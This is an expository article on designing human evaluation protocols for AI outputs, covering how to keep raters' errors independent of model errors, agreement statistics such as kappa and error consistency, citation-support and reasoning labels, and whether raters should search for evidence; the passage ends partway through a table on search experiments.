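# Designing human evaluation protocols that keep raters independent of AI tools and outside sources

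## What a human label checks and what makes it independent

In human evaluation of AI, people called raters (or annotators, assessors or judges) assess a model's output, for example by deciding whether an answer is correct, whether a citation supports the sentence it follows, or whether a chain of reasoning is valid. A label is the judgment a rater records for one item. An evaluation protocol sets the rules for raters, such as what they read and whether they may search the web or use AI tools. These rules matter because developers want a check that doesn't come from the model. A rater who has asked a chatbot or read the model's explanation may repeat the model's mistakes, and the label would then wrongly confirm the output.

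Suppose a model answering a question about a bridge's history writes, "The bridge opened in 1931." That sentence is a claim, a single statement that a rater can judge by itself. The model cites a passage from a local history: "Workers finished the bridge in 1931, and the mayor opened it to traffic the following spring." A rater reads the claim and the passage, then labels the claim "supported" or "contradicted". The right label is "contradicted", because the following spring was in 1932. But "1931" appears close to the word "opened", so a rater who skims will probably pick "supported", for much the same reason that the model got the date wrong.

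Developers use such labels to score models and to train them. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three expert judgements on each of 1,200 model answers, mostly to business and finance questions, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the main model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the main model learns to produce the answers they wrongly prefer.

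The third use is validating an automatic judge, which is a model prompted to grade other models' answers. Judges are cheap, and the usual test is whether their grades match people's. Krumdick and colleagues also made this comparison. When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers with its own answer as the key, its agreement with the experts was only 0.16 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) on questions it could not answer correctly. The experts could expose this weakness because they graded from human-written reference answers and were allowed to use outside resources but not chatbots. If they had consulted GPT-4o, they might have agreed with the judge on wrong answers.

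### Independence and accuracy

A label is independent when, given the right answer, the rater's mistakes do not track the model's. Written out for items whose right answer is y:

P(both err | y) = P(rater errs | y) × P(model errs | y)

Given the right answer, learning that the model got an item wrong should not help you predict whether the rater did. The condition "given the right answer" is needed because the rater and the model will agree on many items by both being right, which is not a sign of dependence. It also matters if the rater and the model each make more errors on contradicted claims than on supported ones, because errors pooled over the two kinds will then look linked even when they are unrelated within each kind.

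The formula fits best when the model gives a verdict on every item, as an automatic judge does. A model that only asserts claims makes an error whenever it asserts a false one. The practical question is whether whatever misled the model also leads raters to accept its false claims.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is a different property. Suppose an automatic judge has labelled 200 claims, of which 100 are actually supported and 100 are actually contradicted. It labelled 160 correctly and made 20 mistakes in each group. Two people then label the same claims.

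The first rater works alone and is bored, and she gets one claim in five wrong. Her labels are not very good, but her errors are independent of the judge's. She errs at the same 20% rate on the claims the judge got wrong (8 of 40) and the claims it got right (32 of 160).

The second rater is conscientious, but he reads the judge's verdict and explanation before he reads the passage. He is right whenever the judge is right, and he catches half of the judge's mistakes but is persuaded by the other half. He is 90% accurate, compared with the first rater's 80%, but all 20 of his errors are ones the judge also made.

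He is the better employee, but it is less clear that he is the better check. The judge is 80% accurate, but it scores 90% against his labels and 68% against hers. Her independence doesn't prevent a misleading score, but it does mean that adding similar raters can correct her errors. If three raters like her vote, and their errors are also unrelated to one another's, the majority is right on about 90% of claims. With five raters, it is right on about 94%. A vote among three raters misled by the same explanations would not correct the errors they share. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelling in education research, uses the standard terms "noise" for random variability in judgement and "bias" for systematic error in one direction. Adding raters reduces noise but not a bias that all of them share.

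### What agreement statistics measure

Studies rarely report independence and instead report agreement, most simply as the percentage of items to which two parties gave the same label. Because there are only two labels, the bored rater and the judge agree both when they are both right (128 claims) and when they are both wrong (8 claims). They therefore agree on 136 of 200 claims, or 68%.

Some of that would happen if neither looked at the claims at all. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts it:

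κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement two parties would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In this example everyone answers "supported" half the time, so C = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bored rater's κ is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36.

The table adds two more imaginary raters. One is never wrong, and the other repeats half of the judge's mistakes and makes 20 of their own. All errors are split evenly between supported and contradicted claims.

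| Rater | Both right | Both wrong | Only judge wrong | Only rater wrong | Agreement | κ on labels | κ on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored, works alone | 128 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Conscientious, reads the judge first | 160 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Never wrong | 160 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Repeats half the judge's errors, adds 20 | 140 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.38 |

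The conventional bands that Thomas and colleagues cite class the conscientious rater's 0.80 as "substantial" agreement and the bored rater's 0.36 as "poor". The most dependent rater in the table gets the best mark. In the last two rows, a perfect rater and a rater who adopted 20 of the judge's errors have identical values on both statistics, so no threshold on either statistic can separate them.

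Kappa on labels discounts agreement from blind guessing but not agreement that comes from both parties being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate, which will agree on at least 81% of items because both are right. High agreement among the raters also doesn't show that their labels are correct. Thomas and colleagues describe a team that codes "student engagement" as raising a hand. Its members can agree perfectly and all miss the quiet student who is following closely.

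The last column applies the same formula to whether each party was right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) developed this measure, called error consistency, to compare people with image classifiers. Two unrelated parties with accuracies p and q should both be right or both be wrong at the rate pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For the bored rater, that rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which matches the observed rate, so her κ on errors is zero. For the conscientious rater, the expected rate is 0.74 and the observed rate is 0.90, so her κ on errors is 0.62.

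Error consistency is much closer to what a designer wants to know, but it has limits. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, the measure is undefined when both parties are perfect, it is zero whenever exactly one of them is, and its possible range shrinks as their accuracies move apart. It also requires known correct answers, which the labels were supposed to supply in most studies.

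People who have never seen a model's output can still be expected to make some of the same errors, because some items, such as the bridge passage, are hard for everybody. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that errors caused by ambiguity in the task will tend to recur in both human and machine labels. Measurements of this overlap vary a good deal. Geirhos and colleagues found error consistency between people and image classifiers close to zero in two of their experiments. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which compared people with 20 models on questions about images, the closest matches between a model and the human consensus reached about 0.4, while individual people matched the rest at up to 0.63. Scores for pairs of human observers also varied, from 0.15 to 0.81, in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of visual grouping.

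A rater can follow every rule and still produce labels that fall short of the strict definition of independence. A sensible comparison is between raters who had contact with a model and similar raters who had none, on the same items. Raters without that contact may provide something models don't. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that, on its subjective tasks, human labellers shared patterns of correlation that none of the tested language models reproduced.

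### How dependence gets in

Designers can do little about shared difficulty. They can do a lot about what reaches the rater.

The most direct way for a model to influence a rater's label is for the rating screen to show the model's own verdict or reasoning. Many evaluation tools do this on purpose, so that a person can correct the judge model's scores where they look wrong. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people tend to settle near the answer they saw first, and that feeding their corrections back to the judge then contaminates the signal meant to fix it. A protocol can guard against this by hiding the model's verdict, at least until the rater has recorded a first label. The drawback, according to the same essay, is that grading a long answer against a complex rubric with no support is tedious, and two people doing it will often disagree.

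A rater may also paste the item into a chatbot without being asked to. This can do harm even if the chatbot comes from a different company than the model under test, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If models erred at random, two that both answered wrongly would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. The models tested did so substantially more often (97% of the time for one closely related pair), and accurate models did so more than weak ones. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the frontier, so the exact rates have probably changed, but the trend gives no reason to think the problem has eased. The protocol therefore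 needs a rule on AI tools and a way to enforce it.

Reading ordinary sources can also compromise a rater's independence, and less noticeably. If the model learned a wrong date from a popular web page, a rater who searches may find the same page, and a growing share of pages may be written by models. Answer keys carry the same risk. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. A rater who trusted that key would have marked correct answers as errors. Protocols can address this risk by specifying which sources raters may consult and checking who wrote them.

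A rater's label can also depend on the model if the model picks the evidence. Suppose the model in the bridge example had quoted only "Workers finished the bridge in 1931". A careful rater, working alone with no AI tool, could well choose "supported". The rater would have judged the text on the screen correctly but still missed the model's error. Designers can have someone other than the model select the passages, or at least show raters the text around each quotation.

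Raters who confer come to share one another's errors. If one of them has consulted the model and argues the point well, the group takes on the model's errors too. Thomas and colleagues object to studies that report discussing disagreements until kappa passed some threshold, since the final figure may reflect little beyond shared habits. The remedy is to have each rater record a label separately and to keep those first labels even if a discussion follows.

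Reviewers who work separately can still share influences. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, consider reviewers who never see earlier judgements but who all lean towards the longer of two answers, or the one shown first. If a label has even odds of being right and reviewers are right 80% of the time, one approval raises the odds to 4 to 1. A second, independent approval raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the length of the answer produced both approvals, the second leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that a system which keeps counting such approvals as separate evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Shuffling the answers deals with the influence of order, but length is harder to neutralise.

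### The medical precedent

Medical researchers have long faced this problem in measuring how well a test detects a disease. They compare the test under study (the index test) with the best available diagnosis (the reference standard), which plays the role of human labels in AI evaluation. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of such studies, describe two ways this comparison goes wrong. In test-review bias, the people who make the reference diagnosis know the index result and lean towards it. In incorporation bias, the index result is formally part of the evidence for the reference diagnosis. One study of MRI scans for multiple sclerosis took its final diagnoses from an expert panel that had seen the MRI results; Reitsma and colleagues suggest withholding those results from the panel. They also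 note that a reference whose errors are unrelated to the test's can make the test look worse than it is, while shared errors can make it look better, as with the 68% and the 90% above. QUADAS-2, the appraisal checklist they recommend, includes a question on whether the assessors of the reference standard worked without knowledge of the index result. (The University of Bristol gives February 2026 as the publication date of a successor, QUADAS-3.) Under STARD, a reporting guideline, authors should state what the assessors knew, and Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that subjective readings are the most vulnerable to this bias. Studies do not always take or report these precautions. Of 18 studies of a blood test for newborn sepsis that *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews, 10 compared it with another test that was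 also a component of the reference diagnosis, and only 2 reported anything about masking. Such flaws tend to inflate accuracy, but the size of the effect is less certain. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* discusses two attempts to measure the effects of design flaws. Both found no statistically significant change for some forms of bias, possibly because the summary measure they used can hide opposite shifts in missed cases and false alarms.

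## Choosing what raters judge: support, truth or reasoning

Designers need to decide what the label means before they can set sensible rules about searching or about what raters may see. For a support question, raters judge whether the supplied evidence (the passages they receive with a claim) backs the claim. For a truth question, they judge whether the claim is right about the world. For a reasoning question, they judge whether each step of the model's argument follows from the evidence and the earlier steps.

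The same sentence can pass one of these and fail the others. Suppose the model from the bridge example tries again and writes, "The bridge opened in 1932." It cites the same local history, in which workers finish the bridge in 1931 and the mayor opens it the following spring. It also shows its reasoning:

1. Workers finished the bridge in 1931.
2. Bridges usually open the year after workers finish them.
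3. So the bridge opened in 1932.

Suppose too that the local historian got the date wrong, and that a newspaper from the time reports a flood that delayed the opening until 1933. The support label is "yes", because the passage puts the opening in the spring after 1931. The truth label is "no". The reasoning label is also "no", because step 2 relies on a made-up rule about bridges when the passage already contained the answer. If step 2 had been "The mayor opened it the following spring", the reasoning label would be "yes" and the truth label would still be "no".

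Everything a rater needs for the support label is on the screen, and searching could only do harm. A rater who found the newspaper might well mark the claim "unsupported", which would be an understandable mistake. For the truth label, the rater needs the newspaper, and a ban on searching would leave only the passage and the rater's memory. For the reasoning label, raters need to see the model's steps, so they cannot give this label under a protocol that hides the model's explanation to avoid swaying them.

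### Support from a quotation

GopherCite, a DeepMind model, answered questions and backed each answer with a verbatim quotation from a page it found through Google Search. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) includes the full instructions to raters. Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page. They marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply in a conversation) and whether it was supported, then picked the better answer and explained their choice in at least seven words.

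The researchers hid the page's address so that raters would assess the quotation by itself. They told raters to use only information from the app and no external tools such as Google Search. They also warned that the answers came from an untrustworthy model, and asked raters to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct". This last instruction suits a support question because it stops raters from worrying about whether the source is reliable.

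The protocol worked as intended for a question about which West Yorkshire town on the River Aire has a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town being home to the Castleford Tigers. The answer is right, but the quotation mentions neither West Yorkshire nor the river. Raters marked the answer plausible and unsupported.

An answer counted as "supported" only if the evidence convinced the rater that the whole answer was true. If the rater happened to know that an answer was false, it counted as "unsupported", however good the quotation. Raters could use outside knowledge to reject an answer but not to accept one. That caution is probably worthwhile for training a model, but it mixes truth into the support label and makes the label depend on who is rating. In the bridge example, a local who remembers the flood would mark the claim "unsupported" and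 everyone else would mark it "supported".

To get truth labels for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues replaced the quotation shown to raters with a list of trusted correct answers and typical wrong ones. Raters did not have to do any research, but their labels could be no more accurate than the list. For a comparison with answers from Reddit, the researchers dropped the support question and let raters weigh how reliable each cited page seemed from its address or title, without visiting it.

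Raters had to agree with the researchers to join the main pool. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons, and only 24 reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers' ratings. This kind of screening removes people who misunderstand the task, but it also favours people who share the researchers' habits. Later agreement within the pool is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people hired without such a test.

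### Support from a whole paper

WikiCrow, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes and cites scientific papers. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia on 240 genes. Four experts graded them in shuffled order, with the references reformatted to hide whether each statement came from WikiCrow or Wikipedia.

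The graders recorded whether each statement had a citation and whether it was "correct as cited", meaning that the cited literature backed it. The instructions told them to ignore whether it was true in general or had support elsewhere. They had links to the cited literature and had to open it, so a rule against leaving the app would have been useless (although the same team's study of contradictions did tell experts to decide from supplied excerpts). What the graders needed were rules for citations that are less than a clean match:

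- Broad background, such as what a protein sequence is, passed without explicit support if an undergraduate biology student would know it. Anything more advanced failed, and so did anything plainly wrong.
- A specific statement that the source did not contain failed, even if it was true.
- If graders could not get hold of a source after trying, they marked the statement "not applicable". With several sources, the statement could still pass if the accessible ones supported it.
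- One unsupported sentence failed the whole statement. Where it was unclear which citation went with which sentence, support from any of them was enough.
- A database link passed if it led to the gene's own page and the fact was there. It failed if the reader would have to run a query and piece the answer together.

The common-knowledge rule deliberately lets graders use some outside knowledge. Without it, they would have to fail sentences that few authors would think to support with a citation. But the rule also requires graders to guess what an undergraduate knows, and two experts can easily guess differently.

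Two or more graders marked 40 of the 375 statements and agreed on 31 of them (77.5%), which Skarlinski and colleagues call good alignment. With so few statements, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 88%. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, because most statements passed. If these 40 had the same mix of verdicts as the full set, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on whether "uncited" and "not applicable" count as separate verdicts. That's respectable for difficult material, but it means that graders still relied a good deal on their own judgment to decide whether a statement was "correct as cited".

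The graders found 83.0% of WikiCrow's statements cited and supported, against 61.5% of Wikipedia's. Because they didn't know which was which, careless mistakes would tend to shrink that gap rather than create it. A reader might question what the gap measures, since the researchers call the figure "accuracy" although 13.6% of the Wikipedia statements failed only because they lacked a citation. Of the 65 statements that had a citation but no support, the researchers attributed 26 to citation problems, where the citation was too broad or another source in the article probably did back the statement. Graders asked whether the statements were true would probably have passed many of those 26.

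### Asking in two stages

Both protocols rely on the rater knowing what the claim means. A model's answer may be "He was 25 years old", and the rater has to work out who "he" is and what time the answer refers to. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with guidelines called Attributable to Identified Sources, which split the task in two.

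In the first stage, the rater sees the model's response and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of the information is interpretable. If the rater says yes, they then see the source and say whether it fully supports everything in the response. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first was crucial to getting strict judgements. Raters who see the source from the start can use it to work out what a vague sentence must have meant, and then find that the source supports it.

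In the second stage, raters put "according to the document" in front of the response and ask whether the result is accurate. If the document gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened and the response gives "late 1904", the response fails. Raters must ignore whether the document is correct or trustworthy, which is a matter for a separate task. If understanding the source requires expert knowledge, they flag the item instead of guessing.

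These rules lead to different labels for the same item:

| Situation | GopherCite, Menick and colleagues | WikiCrow, Skarlinski and colleagues | Two-stage guidelines, Rashkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source backs a specific claim that the rater knows is false | Unsupported | Correct as cited | Supported |
| The claim is true, but the source lacks a detail | Unsupported | Incorrect, unless the detail is undergraduate knowledge | Not fully supported |
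| The rater cannot open or follow the source | Unsupported | Not applicable, if no accessible source is enough | Flagged |

Nine full-time raters applied the two-stage guidelines, with five rating each item. On the support question, their agreement across four datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the researchers also rated 50 items from each of two datasets. Agreement between them and the raters was lower, at 0.61 and 0.54, and the researchers tended to be stricter. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) later used the same two questions with three raters and required two votes to count an answer as attributable.

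A high support score doesn't necessarily mean an answer is good. The raters judged 99.4% of interpretable news summaries to be supported when a system had copied sentences out of the article, and 54.1% when the summaries were made from the journalists' own highlights. The journalists may well have known things that weren't in the article.

### What raters already know

Instructions can't remove raters' background knowledge, which can affect whether they think a source supports a claim. Rashkin and colleagues give an invented example in which a source lists the running times of three films and a model adds them up to get the length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The source supports the total only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy, and most raters probably won't notice that they supplied this fact themselves. In the real data, one passage credits "mayer" with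 founding a charitable fund, and the model's response credits John Mayer. The regular raters accepted this and the researchers did not, possibly because some people used background knowledge to decide who "mayer" was.

That is harmless when the guess is right, but it undermines independence when the rater and the model have picked up the same mistake. If everyone in the county believes the bridge opened in 1931, a rater may take "finished the bridge in 1931" to mean it opened that year, just as the model did. A ban on searching can't prevent this, because the rater already held the belief.

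The most practical remedy is to have raters mark the words that support the claim. A rater who has to highlight "Workers finished the bridge in 1931" has a chance to notice that finishing a bridge isn't the same as opening it. If she misses this, a second person who sees only the highlighted words may catch it. Raters can't highlight words that aren't there, so those who choose "unsupported" should have to name the part of the claim that the passage leaves out. Otherwise "unsupported" will be the quicker choice, and tired raters will tend to pick it.

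Written reasons serve some of the same purpose but take more time. In the pilot for the two-stage guidelines, raters had to justify every label, and a conversational item took 375 seconds on average. At the start of the main study, which didn't require justifications, it took 137 seconds. Practice explains some of the drop, but Rashkin and colleagues attribute most of it to raters no longer typing out their reasons. A study on a tight budget could ask for reasons during training and on a random sample afterwards.

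It also helps to ask raters whether they believed the claim before reading the passage. If the believers accept noticeably more claims than other raters on the same items, they are probably judging partly from memory. Another option is to change a date in a few passages and see which raters still answer with the original date.

### Judging reasoning step by step

A protocol that asks raters to judge reasoning must also define what makes a step good. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes context faithfulness, where the supplied text supports or entails each step, from process faithfulness, where the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Raters can judge context faithfulness by reading, but they cannot see the model's internal process. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also cites a study in which people could not infer causal links between steps of a model's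 reasoning.

The most discouraging evidence on whether people can judge reasoning comes from *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026). Raters read a model's multi-step reasoning alongside its evidence, scored the reasoning's faithfulness on a five-point scale, and said whether it contained an unsupported claim. Ten people rated 30 items in Korean from FEVER, a set of claims for checking against Wikipedia. Three people rated 200 items in English from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts. Two people were in both groups.

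Agreement on the five-point scale was hardly better than chance. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was at most 0.018 in either group. All three English raters gave the same score on 4.5% of items, while three people picking scores evenly at random would agree on 4%.

Shin treats the two people who rated both sets as a test-retest, and reports that their average scores shifted by 0.8 and 1.4 points. But the language, subject and items all changed too, so this doesn't show that either person would have scored the same item differently on another day. The shift looks more like regression to the mean, because these two were the harshest and most lenient raters in the Korean group. They averaged 1.97 and 4.68 there, and the harsh one flagged every item as containing an unsupported claim, while the lenient one flagged 5%. In English, their averages moved closer together,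 to 2.77 and 3.28. Shin also reports near-zero agreement between raters from different groups, but most of those pairs had no items in common, so it's unclear what that figure measures.

A study with so few raters can't show that people are unable to judge reasoning, and Shin leaves open whether training or expertise would help. But the study does give a reason to avoid giving a whole chain of reasoning a single score. κ between pairs of English raters ranged from 0.15 to 0.58 on the yes/no question, but was about zero when the same people rated the same items on the scale.

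Pham and colleagues asked narrower questions and got much better agreement. They trained four people with some knowledge of language-model reasoning on a list of error types and split them into two pairs. Each rater saw the source text and all the steps, and labelled every step as faithful or unfaithful before any discussion. Across 2,044 steps, κ was 0.82, even though the researchers had picked chains of reasoning on which three AI judges disagreed. A fifth person settled conflicts. The step-by-step format may have helped, but the raters also had more training, and they first decided which chains were suitable for the task, which may have removed some awkward ones.

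The final answer is a poor way to judge the reasoning. In the same data, 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

Despite the high agreement, these labels aren't fully independent of AI. The error types that raters learned came from a model's critiques of faulty steps, which the researchers grouped by computer and then merged by hand. People also labelled only the chains on which the three AI judges disagreed, so they never saw cases where all three had made the same mistake. The labels in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) are even less independent, because annotators started with pre-filled step labels and corrected them. If an annotator left a label unchanged, nobody can tell whether she checked it.

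*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of whether written reasoning affects a model's answer, offers a better example. Two people labelled 500 items from separately shuffled files, with all machine labels hidden and no discussion until both had finished. An earlier pilot had found 91% agreement between a person and the AI judge on one benchmark, but it used only 23 items from an easy sample. In the larger study, people agreed with the judge on only 73.8% of the 107 items it had labelled.

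Some questions about reasoning may be too vague for raters to answer consistently. When annotators in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) labelled the style of models' reasoning, their agreement (κ) was 0.29 for a model trained to reason at length and 0.15 for its ordinary counterpart. A revised labelling scheme raised agreement to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the ordinary one.

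### Grading proofs

Mathematical proofs are well suited to judging reasoning, because a proof is valid only if its steps are. Graders usually see more than the proof itself. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts saw the problem, the official marking scheme, a reference solution and the proof to be graded. They separately scored all 48 proofs from 0 to 7, with written justifications, and then agreed on consensus grades. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) saw the problem, a reference solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, and could abstain if it was too difficult for them to judge. After several hundred proofs, the organisers added AI-written summaries to the screen, so the later labels were made with AI help.

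A reference solution helps a grader see how far an attempt got, but it can also make a valid proof that takes another route look wrong. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader struggled to gauge progress without a reference or marking scheme, especially on problems it couldn't solve, and the same is probably true of people. Graders also need to know which text counts as the proof, because models often abandon one approach and start again. The same paper reports that people grade the final argument, while one automatic grader gave near-zero scores to correct proofs because of errors in the abandoned attempts.

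At research level, there may be no marking scheme at all. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 mathematicians to referee 39 AI-written proofs of ten unpublished results. The organisers replaced the names of the AI systems with animal names and obtained at least two reports on each proof. Referees chose among four verdicts, from "essentially flawless" to rejection. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgements. (A third batch, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes, tested five systems in October 2026.)

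The referees often found that proofs worked out routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest ones superficially. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. A referee who read only the proof could easily miss this, so even judging reasoning can require outside sources when a step depends on a citation.

Experts with the right background and the full proof still disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused these reports to build a test for automatic checkers. It dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors, which left about 30 proofs, and kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. A single referee per proof would not have revealed the disagreement over the other 14 or so.

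## Choosing the evidence and deciding whether raters may search

Raters who judge whether evidence supports a claim depend on whoever chose the passages they see. In the bridge example, a model that picks its own evidence shows them the local history, which dates the opening to 1932, but not the newspaper that dates it to 1933. Raters can still check the citation, but they can't tell what the model missed. Neither can anyone who later treats their labels as evidence that the claim is true.

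### Who picks the evidence

The problem is worse if a model mostly searches for evidence that supports the answer it already has. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that search for answers, traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved documents, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search found a document that supported the right answer, the models used it less than a third of the time. The study didn't measure how one-sided the retrieved documents were, but a model that starts with 1932 as the bridge's opening date will probably search for 1932 and find the local history, so a single error can produce both the claim and the evidence for it.

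One alternative is to have a separate system do the searching. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, hired 34 people to write answers of about 250 words and gave them the 20 passages that a search system had ranked highest for each question. They chose a system focused on recall, meaning finding as much of the relevant material as possible. The researchers also banned language models and logged keystrokes to enforce the ban. The writers rated the passages' quality at a median of 4 out of 5, but they rated their own expertise at a median of 1 out of 5, so they had little basis for noticing anything the search had missed.

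If the separate system is also an AI model, it may share the first model's mistakes, and its results depend heavily on what the researchers ask it to find. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model, each of 1,266 questions along with its known answer, and asked for web pages that supported the answer. People then checked the pages. This is a sensible way to document a known answer but would be a bad way to check a doubtful one, since a system that looks only for support will tend to return only support. It would be better to ask for evidence on both sides, or to ask the open question, "When did the bridge open?" Reviewers in *LiveBrowseComp* did something similar when they had several models propose rival answers to each question and then checked by hand whether any fitted.

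A person can also pick the passages, preferably someone who has seen the question but not the model's answer. A local librarian might well find the newspaper. The study has to pay for that search before any rater starts, but one search can serve every rater on the item. Ideally, the searcher lists every page they visit, as the question writers for *LiveBrowseComp* did, so that a reviewer can see where they looked.

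The last option is to give raters the whole document. This protects them from a quotation the model cut short, but not from a bad choice of document, because the model may still have chosen it.

The main drawback of longer evidence is reading time. Gienapp and colleagues treated 120 words in 20 seconds as fast reading. At that pace, a rater needs 10 seconds to read a 60-word quotation, about five and a half minutes for twenty 100-word passages, and about 17 minutes for a 6,000-word paper. For 200 claims, each rater would need roughly half an hour, 18 hours or 56 hours respectively, not counting time to think. Raters can search within a paper instead of reading it all, but then they may miss a caveat on another page.

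This extra work affects what studies choose to measure. When Gienapp and colleagues had 420 other people compare finished answers in pairs, they left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources, because judging either would have required comparing the answers closely with the passages. Without that step, the judges needed about 100 seconds per pair.

### What happened when raters searched

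When someone else picks the evidence, every rater on an item lacks the same information. Raters who search for themselves may find different things, so their mistakes might differ too.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, tested this with raters from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The raters scored 374 news articles, six of which went offline before the study ended, from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). Some raters only read the article. Others also had to search for evidence, then submit their search terms and a link to the best page they found. A third group read up to four of the searchers' links: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives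 rated each article.

Four journalists also rated the articles. The researchers then asked how well a rater panel's average score predicted one journalist's score, and how many raters it took to predict that score as well as one, two or three other journalists did.

| | No research | Own search | Links others found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
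| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average scores | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Both kinds of research brought raters' judgments closer to the journalists' and brought liberals' and conservatives' judgments closer to each other. On political articles from one of the study's two collections, the correlation between liberals and conservatives rose from 0.69 to 0.81 when raters did their own searches and to 0.79 when they used shared links, but it barely changed on the other collection.

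The last two columns are the most relevant to independence. Raters who read shared links agreed more with one another than raters who searched alone, and individually the two groups predicted the journalists' judgments about equally well. But panels of raters who read shared links predicted those judgments less well than panels of raters who searched alone, so a designer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the wrong protocol. With five raters per panel, searching alone did better in 98.4% of random resamples of the articles. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led raters to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

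Searching also costs more per rating, and the researchers paid 50 cents without research and a dollar with it. They estimate that matching one journalist cost $5.50 without research, using eleven raters, and $4 with it. But their results imply that eight raters would be enough without research, which would also cost $4. Searching did save money at a higher standard, since eight raters who searched ($8) matched two journalists and 54 raters who hadn't searched ($27) did not.

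However, only 28% of the people assigned to search on their own got through the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only read, so the searchers who qualified may have been more diligent to begin with. The journalists also searched, using the same form as these raters, so some of the extra agreement may come from both groups finding the same pages. If a page was wrong, they would have agreed on the error.

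Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, got a much less encouraging result. In five experiments, they asked people whether popular news articles were true and compared the answers with verdicts from professional fact-checkers. Experiments 1 and 5 compared people who were asked to search online with people who weren't. In the other three, the same people answered before and after searching. The table shows the change in the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

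| Experiment | When people rated the articles | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Three to six months later, same articles as in 2 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Within 72 hours, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
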